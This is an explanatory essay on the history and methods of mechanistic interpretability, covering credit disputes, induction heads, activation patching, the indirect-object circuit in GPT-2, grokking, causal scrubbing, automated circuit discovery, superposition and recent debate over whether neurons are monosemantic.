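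Credit for the idea of superposition is less clear-cut. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote about "entangled" representations in 2012, and Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used the word "superposition" in 2016 for the way a word's vector combines its several meanings. Olah's group later used the same word for the way image models spread features over neurons. Amodei acknowledges that Arora had the basic idea first, but credits Anthropic with recognising how central the problem would be for language models and giving the hypothesis a strong theoretical basis. That division of credit seems reasonable, although the Circuits thread included little about the older research.

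A third case concerns Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley. In 2022 it published causal scrubbing, a method for testing an explanation by swapping activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable. A reader pointed out online that the method closely resembled Geiger's work. One of its developers replied that the team had known that work well and considered its own method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it.

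Other members defended the community more generally, with some arguing on the forums that groups in every science work on the same idea under different names, that a new framing can be productive, and that critics should show which experiments the newcomers had duplicated. Amodei accepts that people have tried to explain neural networks for almost as long as the networks have existed, and credits Olah with the ambition to understand everything in them. He also complains of resistance from academia, citing reports that ICML rejected a popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability on what looked like a pretext, though he says he does not know whether the reports are true.

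The critics are right that the newcomers often failed to cite earlier work, and with activation patching this obscured who had introduced a central method. Their case is much weaker if they mean that the newcomers only repeated old results. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves write that the circuits approach was new in computer vision, and they credit the induction-head work with going beyond earlier studies of single attention heads by explaining how pairs of heads work together.

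### How a few researchers became a few hundred

In 2022 the newer community was still a small part of interpretability research. A survey from that year, *Toward Transparent AI*, gave circuits one of its 21 subsections on methods.

Nanda did more than anyone else to make the subject easy to enter. After leaving Anthropic, he wrote tutorials, a glossary and lists of open problems, and created TransformerLens, a free software library for recording and changing a language model's activations. He now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which has since moved towards what he calls a more pragmatic vision in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review of the field, identifies seven introductions as the most accessible, mostly blog posts and lists. Nanda wrote three, and Olah wrote another three, alone or with colleagues.

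This way of recruiting people also helped prolong the quarrel. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, popular guides often begin their reading lists on language models in 2021 or 2022. Someone who learned the subject from such a guide could easily reinvent a method from 2019 without knowing it existed.

Training programmes brought in people universities might have missed. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, started in 2021 and became an important route into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Redwood ran a programme in Berkeley where beginners learned by doing interpretability research.

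According to the timeline in Saphra and Wiegreffe's slides, the community then moved into academic institutions. The first academic conference papers explicitly presented as mechanistic interpretability appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. MIT hosted a workshop the same year. In 2024 ICML held its first workshop on the subject, and researchers in New England started a regional series.

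Nobody seems to have counted the field's members carefully. Wiblin writes in the introduction to his July 2025 interview with Nanda that the field had grown from "a handful" of researchers five years earlier to hundreds. In the interview, Nanda estimates "a couple of hundred". These are insiders' estimates, and they depend on who counts as a member. Part of the growth also came from relabeling, which doesn't require anyone to do different research. Many NLP researchers started to call their work mechanistic once the term attracted students and grants.

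The relabelling has at least made the boundary less important. Geiger and Nanda both helped organise the 2024 ICML workshop. Bau, Geiger, Nanda and researchers from Anthropic co-authored the 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explicitly uses the name for earlier and parallel work on language and images as well as for Olah's line. In August 2025 Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, invited academic and industry researchers to a joint meeting on the next five years. In a paper for that meeting, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) wrote that everyone in the field was used to scepticism or outright dismissal, so the two communities now had critics in common. The separation persists in places, however. Saphra and Wiegreffe noted in slides from late 2024 that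 members of the newer community still rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations.

### What "founder" can mean

Olah named the field, and nobody seriously contests that. He also has the best claim to founding its research programme, the attempt to explain all of one trained network, feature by feature and weight by weight. But he had partners in that work from the start, and a fair account of the curve detector studies would include Cammarata and Goh.

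The methods have no single founder. Erhan's group introduced feature visualisation in 2009, NLP researchers developed probing, and Vig's and Geiger's groups brought activation patching to neural networks. Sparse autoencoders, later the newer community's best-known tool, came from signal processing.

Different people built the field's community. Wiblin calls Nanda one of the field's founding figures, which makes sense because Nanda taught a large share of the people now working in it, though the main claims about circuits were in print before Nanda began to publish on them. The organisers of BlackboxNLP, including Belinkov, played a similar part in NLP several years earlier.

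Mechanistic interpretability, under the narrow, causal definition, began at least twice. In 2020, Olah's team was removing neurons from an image classifier while Vig's and Geiger's groups were intervening on the internals of language models. Neither side depended on the other, so activation patching would probably exist today without Olah. It is harder to say whether anyone else would have spent months studying ten curve detectors or persuaded a leading AI company to make that kind of research part of its purpose.

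## Reverse-engineering small language models, 2021 to 2023

Olah's group at Anthropic began its work on language models with small transformers. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and omitted the feed-forward layers, on which they had made little progress. They could describe the remaining parts, the residual stream and the attention heads, with a few matrix products.

### Where a head reads from and what it copies

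Elhage and colleagues treat the residual stream as a channel through which layers communicate, even when they are dozens of layers apart. If one layer writes to the stream with the matrix W_out and a later layer reads from it with W_in, the product W_in W_out gives the strength of the connection between them.

The residual stream is crowded. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers together have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. Attention heads can avoid interfering with each other by writing in different directions. Some heads and neurons also seem to free up space by writing the negative of what an earlier layer wrote.

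Each head has four matrices, which work in pairs. The first pair sets how much attention position i pays to position j:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. W_Q turns the first into a "query" and W_K turns the second into a "key", and the score is high when the two match. The head converts its scores into shares Aᵢⱼ, and the second pair of matrices then produces the output:

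output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

W_V selects the information to move, and W_O sets how the head writes it into the stream at position i. The four matrices act only as the products W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V, known as QK and OV. QK determines where the head reads from, and OV determines what it copies from there.

In a one-layer model, researchers can translate both products into words. They multiply them by W_E, the table that turns tokens into vectors, and by W_U, the weights that turn the final vector into scores for the next token:

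QK circuit = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

OV circuit = W_U W_O W_V W_E

Each result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table might show that "in" attends to an earlier "keep", and the OV table might show that attending to "keep" makes "mind" more likely, as in "keep that in mind". The tables also explain some odd errors. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … at mind" more likely, because the OV table doesn't depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at".

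With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, however, one such table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to knowing how to query a large database. The algorithm is fully understood, but the model is too large for anyone to keep in mind all at once.

### How an induction head works

Ten of the 12 heads in their one-layer model mostly copied earlier tokens to places where those tokens were plausible. With a second layer, a model can copy more precisely, because the later heads can use what the earlier ones wrote. Suppose a model has read "blue kite fell blue". If the pattern repeats, the next token is "kite", and two heads working together can predict it:

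1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before. At "kite", it reads "blue" and adds to the residual stream the information that "blue" came just before.
2. An induction head in the second layer is active at the second "blue". Its query matches positions that come right after a "blue". The key at "kite" fits, thanks to the previous-token head.
3. The induction head copies "kite" to the current position and raises its score as the next token.

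If the match has a score of 4 and the other three positions have scores of 0, "kite" receives e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + 3), or about 95%, of the attention. The rule works whatever the two tokens are. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this on sequences of random tokens repeated several times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. They also checked the weights of their two-layer model and found that, in all its induction heads, QK tended to match a token with itself and OV tended to raise the score of whichever token the head read.

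### Do induction heads explain learning from context?

Language models predict a text better the more of it they have processed, which researchers call in-context learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might cause most in-context learning, even in large models. They measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, and followed 34 models through training.

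In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in error rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction error, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name came up again, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

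Induction heads formed at the same time as the jump in in-context learning, but the two could have had a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also ran experiments that altered the models. They changed the architecture so that each head could blend a position's key with the key before it, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump for the first time, and deeper models showed it earlier. The researchers then removed induction heads from small trained models. In those without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to depend on these heads.

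They did not run this removal test on their large models. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as medium in strength and correlational. They had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, and other mechanisms that combine several layers could have formed during the same period of training. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they did find induction heads that also helped with translation or matched abstract patterns, which makes a wider role plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

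In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters could learn a task from ten examples in a prompt. To do this, the models relied mainly on function-vector heads, which are attention heads whose activations represent the task. To find these heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted a head's average activation from prompts with correct answers, and checked whether the right answer became more likely.

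Some heads score fairly high on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt removed each type while sparing the strongest heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy little more than removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it considerably. On the measure Olsson's team had used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

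The two results are compatible if induction heads mainly help to predict repeated material in a text and function-vector heads mainly help to pick up a task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the first part. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic token sequences no better than chance. But the paper compared this with removing random heads, so it doesn't rule out a contribution from function-vector heads. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

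### Activation patching, step by step

Removing a head can show that the model needs it, but not which information it carries. Activation patching can test that, as in the example of Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth. The full procedure has three runs:

1. Clean run: The model processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the researcher saves all its activations. The result is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
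2. Corrupted run: The model processes the same sentence, except that Mary now gives the drink. The correct answer becomes "John", so the result should be negative.
3. Patched run: The model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher replaces the activations of one component with the saved ones. All later components recompute their activations from there.

The researcher repeats the third run for every component and averages over many pairs of sentences. Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* gives the usual normalised score:

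share recovered = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

If the clean result is 3, the corrupted result is −3 and the patched result is 1.5, the calculation is (1.5 + 3) ÷ (3 + 3) = 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75, so the component recovers 75% of the effect.

That doesn't mean it accounts for 75% of the computation. Restoring one of two heads may recover nothing if the model needs both, or 100% if either is enough. The choice of corrupted sentence also limits what the experiment can find. Both sentences above begin with the same clause containing Mary and John, so patching can reveal components that track which name is repeated, but not those that detect that the words are names.

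### Twenty-six heads that find the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues used sentences like these in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the most detailed study of a language model's behaviour up to then. They studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the correct name higher than the other name in 99.3% of cases, and the correct name's score was 3.56 higher on average.

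Wang's team needed a more precise form of patching, because a head can affect the output directly or through other heads. In path patching, the researcher changes one head's activations, holds all other heads at their original values, and records what reaches a chosen receiver. In a final run, the researcher changes only the receiver, using the recorded values. The team started at the output, found the heads that affect it directly, then found the heads that affect those, and continued working backwards.

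The circuit they found carries out a simple procedure: note the names, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the other. It has seven classes of heads:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
| Previous-token | 2 | Record "John" at the position after its first appearance |
| Induction | 4 | Use that record to detect the repetition by a second route |
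| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end and steer attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Take over when the researchers remove the name-movers |

Unexpectedly, the induction heads help to mark where "John" first appeared, rather than copying a name as they would in a repeated text. Later heads use that location to avoid the name. When the researchers changed the location and name signals separately, location had more than twice the effect.

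Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit in three ways, including for faithfulness and minimality. To test faithfulness, they replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit alone achieved 87% of the full model's score. To test minimality, they checked that every head in the circuit accounted for some of the score, and each accounted for at least 1% under suitable conditions.

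The third test, completeness, is whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. They did when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, so the circuit is missing something. A simpler version without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model's score (a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46), so faithfulness alone could not have identified the more complete circuit.

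The discovery of backup heads has the widest consequences. When the researchers removed all three name-movers, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. This shows that a part can be important even if removing it has little effect. Wang's team suspect the backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

Wang's team also used the circuit to work out how to mislead the model. If the model rules out the repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about John lowered it to 0.4%. The team admit that someone could have found such examples without the circuit. They also left the feed-forward layers largely unexplained, although the model could not do the task without the feed-forward layers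 after the first.

### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained the feed-forward part of a network that learned only one task. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, to add each pair and give the remainder after division by 113. At first it memorised the training pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the unseen pairs right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

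The network treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, and it uses several clocks that turn at different speeds. For inputs a and b, a possible answer c and a speed w = 2πk ÷ 113, it computes:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

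sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The look-up table for the input tokens supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. Attention and the feed-forward layer combine them as in the first two lines, and the output weights compute the third line, which equals 1 when c is correct and is lower otherwise.

The network analysed in most detail uses five speeds, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single speed would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is too high by eight scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At the other four speeds, that wrong answer scores −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. If all five speeds count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

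The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five speeds, reproduce the map from neurons to output scores with an error below 0.55%. When Nanda and colleagues removed these speeds from the network, its performance fell to chance, but it improved slightly when they removed everything else. Replacing the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines cut its already tiny prediction error by about four fifths.

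They also used the account to explain grokking. They tracked the five speeds through training and found that the general method developed gradually while the network still got most unseen pairs wrong. The sudden improvement came later, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

Networks can also learn other algorithms for this task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that different training settings led to different mechanisms. Multiplication looked much messier because researchers found contributions from every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent messiness to their choice of mathematical tool. With a tool suited to multiplication, researchers again see a few clear frequencies and find that the network converts multiplication into addition.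 For remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 is equivalent to 3² and 6 to 3³, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5.

### Causal scrubbing

By the end of 2022, researchers were checking their explanations differently in each study. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a general test. The researcher states an explanation as a diagram of calculation steps and matches each step to a part of the network. A program then swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

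Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher claims that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. A should then reach the same result for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The program may therefore swap A's activations between these inputs, but not B's, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. It may replace C's activations with those from any input.

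The program works back from the output, making as many such swaps as the explanation allows. It then compares the network's average performance with the swaps to its performance without them. A large drop means the explanation is missing something the network uses.

Redwood Research prefers to swap in activations from another input rather than use the older practices of setting activations to zero or to their average. The older practices can push the network into states it never normally enters, so the resulting damage may have nothing to do with the explanation being tested. Activations from another input stay in the usual range but carry no information about the current answer.

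The method let researchers examine accepted explanations in finer detail. Olsson's team had shown that removing induction heads harms in-context learning, but that result doesn't explain how the heads work. Redwood tested a specific account of them in a two-layer model and improved it step by step. It also applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Redwood acknowledges that an explanation can pass the test and still be wrong, because the method checks only which inputs are interchangeable at each step.

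### Automated circuit discovery and how to score it

Causal scrubbing needs a person to propose an explanation first. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automated an earlier stage, the search for the parts of the model involved. Its algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a network of connected heads and feed-forward layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each connection, it substitutes activations from a corrupted input and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a threshold, it deletes the connection. Whatever remains is the circuit.

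The 2023 paper claims only that ACDC recovered most of a known circuit, judged against earlier manual work, though the later overview credits it with rediscovering complete circuits, including the indirect-object one. ACDC also doesn't explain what the remaining parts do, and it may well discard a backup head, which contributes little while the main heads work.

Newer methods such as edge attribution patching (EAP) are faster because they estimate the effect of each substitution from the model's gradients instead of running the model for each one, but the circuits they find can be fragile. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit that EAP found in GPT-2 from sentences with two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Because even the first score is very low, the result casts more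 doubt on EAP when limited to 5% of the connections than on the circuit that Wang's team found by hand.

Researchers now pay as much attention to scoring circuits as to finding them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that most studies keep all outgoing connections of the selected heads, even those the method did not select. This can make a circuit look better than it is. High average scores can also hide failures on individual inputs. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, uses six measures because switching from one measure to another can reverse the ranking of methods. One of the six is whether a method finds the same circuit again in new samples of data.

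The most direct check uses small networks whose circuits are known in advance, such as those in the benchmark InterpBench. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran ACDC, EAP and two other methods on it, 30 times per task. A worse circuit sometimes scored higher on faithfulness than a better one of the same size that the same method had found. Better search algorithms would not solve this problem, because the error comes from choosing among the circuits they find. This finding also fits later proofs that several circuits can account for the same behaviour.

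Nobody knows the true circuits in ordinary language models, so *MechRL* (2026), which trains an AI agent to find circuits, checks whether a circuit contains the components that people identified earlier, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether it does better than the same number of random connections. The first check is only as good as the human analysis, and Wang's team had shown that theirs was incomplete.

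Famous circuits have also become less useful for testing AI agents, because an agent that appears to rediscover one may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main types of heads in the indirect-object circuit, with specific head numbers, but wrongly credits the study to Anthropic.

Most of these methods still work with whole heads and feed-forward layers, and no score can make up for a poor choice of parts. Elhage and colleagues noted that feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They thought the clearest way to understand these layers would be to interpret each neuron individually, but they had found few neurons that made sense on their own.

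## Superposition: why one neuron responds to several things

Many neurons in the feed-forward layers of language models seem to be polysemantic, like the neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as directions that overlap slightly. If each neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out that the network would use many of those neurons for parts and variants, such as a dog's face.

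The hypothesis relies on a fact of geometry. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more if the angles can be a few degrees off. Directions that are not at exact right angles interfere with one another, so when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears slightly active too. This matters less if most features are rarely active, as is probably the case, since very little text is about any one person, place or grammatical oddity.

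*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, each along a diagonal between the neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the layer isn't using superposition, because it has no more features than dimensions. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

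### A network with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training can produce superposition at all. In an ordinary network nobody knows the true list of features, so they invented one. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

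h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction the network gives to one feature. Wᵀ reads the features back by taking dot products with the same directions, b adds a constant to each reading, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The table WᵀW shows how much each feature adds to the readings of the others.

Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

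L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the network represented the five most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. As the features were active less often, it began to store additional ones in overlapping directions. The overlap affected the less important features first and gradually spread to the most important. A version without the ReLU represented only the top five, however rarely the features were active.

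The first overlapping arrangement to appear was a pair of features pointing in opposite directions, which shows why the ReLU is essential. Suppose one feature points right and the other left along a single line. If only the first is active, at 0.8, the raw readings are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns the false −0.8 into 0. If both are active at 0.8, they cancel and both outputs are 0. Two features can therefore share one dimension as long as they rarely occur together.

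### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features and two dimensions, the most even arrangement is a regular pentagon, in which neighbouring directions are 72° apart. Call the features A to E, in order around the circle, and give each direction a length of 1. The overlap between neighbours is cos 72° = 0.309, and between features two steps apart it is cos 144° = −0.809. A bias of −0.309 is just enough to remove the leak to the neighbours:

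| Active, at a value of 1 | Raw readings for A, B, C, D, E | After the bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

When A is active alone, the network identifies it correctly but outputs 0.691 instead of 1. Longer directions and a larger bias could correct that, though weak activations would still come out too low. Neighbouring features cause no trouble when they are active together, but A and C do, because their directions are 144° apart and nearly cancel. What remains points exactly along B, so the network misses both A and C and detects B, which is absent.

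Such collisions become less common as features become rarer. If each feature is active half the time, 84% of the inputs that contain any feature contain at least two. The share falls to 20% if each is active a tenth of the time, and to 2% if each is active a hundredth of the time. At that point, representing five features with an occasional error is better than representing two with none.

Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to compute absolute values on features in superposition, so superposition can support calculation as well as storage. They suggested that a real network may be a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. They showed that superposition can occur in networks whose inputs they built from sparse, separate features, but wrote that it was very unclear how far the results apply to real networks.

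### Features that are not single directions

The toy model assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which activations are a weighted sum of feature directions:

activations = f₁W₁ + f₂W₂ + …

Here f₁ is the strength of the first feature and W₁ is its direction. The best-known evidence that networks represent features as directions is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The calculation that detects a feature need not be linear. A network may need many layers and a complicated calculation to work out whether a text is sarcastic, and still record the answer along one direction. Elhage and colleagues expect networks to favour this format because they consist largely of multiplications and additions, and these are enough to extract a feature stored as a direction.

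Some features don't fit on a line. The standard example in language models is the days of the week, which appear to lie in order on a circle. The circle places Sunday next to Monday, while a line would put them at opposite ends. The network that adds numbers as angles is a particularly well-tested example, and it needs two directions for each of its circles.

Steering is harder when a model represents a concept as a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from any day. Adding more of the Monday direction also leaves the circle, and "very strongly Monday" has no meaning. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* warns that steering along a straight line can have no effect or make a model incoherent if a concept's geometry is more complicated.

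The hypothesis can still hold if we treat the two directions a circle spans as separate features, and Elhage and colleagues note that even non-linear representations can count as linear ones with more exotic features. That keeps the formula true but makes it less informative, since a person can't interpret either feature without the other. It seems better to accept that some features occupy a plane or a curved shape. Such features can still be in superposition, because planes can overlap slightly just as lines can.

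### The evidence in real models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for superposition in language models using probes limited to k neurons, rather than every neuron in a layer. They varied k to see how many neurons a feature required. If one neuron is enough, the feature may have a neuron of its own. In several Pythia models, many neurons were polysemantic, but small combinations of them identified a feature cleanly, as expected under superposition. However, probes show only a correlation between neuron activity and a feature.

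Two other results also suggest superposition. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* recovered curve detectors from combinations of neurons. In 2023, researchers had GPT-4 write short descriptions of all of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

All of this is evidence that researchers could not describe most neurons, but superposition is only one possible reason. The descriptions may have been bad, or a neuron may track a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines someone who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. The examples that activate it would look unrelated to that person, but a physicist would see at once what they had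 in common.

### Cammarata's challenge

Cammarata, who had helped introduce the idea of superposition in image models, argued on 15 October 2026 that the idea was mostly a mistake. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls informal and a working hypothesis, returns to the cat-and-car neuron that he and Olah had helped make famous. He looked at the old images again, asked what single thing they might show, and concluded that the neuron detects V shapes, which are common to cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

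An ingenious person can find something that any two pictures share, so the proposal is worth little unless it predicts new cases. It does predict some. IBTimes UK, in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, and Hindustan Times, in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, report that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

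Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit in which a car feature spreads into dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, a later neuron should recover it from their combined activity. He finds none that does, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. The absence of such a neuron seriously weakens the original example. The lack of other published circuits is weaker evidence, because such circuits would be very hard to read if superposition is real.

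His best experiment was on InceptionV1's last layer, where almost no neurons had made sense. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with more modern design choices that help deep layers learn. He then found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Since the number of neurons hadn't changed, a shortage of them can't explain why the original ones were so hard to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The small ones had neurons for broad concepts, such as cars in general, and the large ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. He did not see small networks combining unrelated things in one neuron.

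He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic. Another neuron responded to "pr", to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. *I Can See Everything*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Cammarata as saying he thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" words in both.

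Cammarata's main estimate for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron that represents one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one job each. He warns that the percentages also depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

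Mowshowitz rightly objects to comparing the 90% with the 1.7% from 2023, as many readers did, because the models, tools and standards all differ. A fairer comparison is with Cammarata's new look at GPT-2 XL itself. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons, Hindustan Times reports. The statistical error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points. But having one main meaning is an easier standard to meet than having a description that accounts for half of the neuron's behaviour, so some of the improvement still comes from the change of measure.

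### Tests of the claim since October

The technical paper followed on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results don't directly test the 90% figure. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. They infer that a neuron's strong activations account for most of its effect on the model's predictions.

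They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This was a fairly easy test, because random text seldom resembles what a specialised neuron responds to. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

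Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one that responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. Whether that neuron has one job or two depends on whether the shared ending "-ado" counts as a connection. Much of the disagreement about what percentage of neurons are polysemantic comes from judgments like this. Tigges and colleagues avoid the problem partly by grouping a neuron's activations by how the rest of the network uses them, rather than by whether the texts look alike to a person.

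Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for the claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of an Anthropic fellowship, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined each neuron's output, which is what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

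*Part 2* of the same study compared neurons with tools that require training. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models through neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. If neurons were arbitrary bundles of concepts, they would probably do much worse at both tasks.

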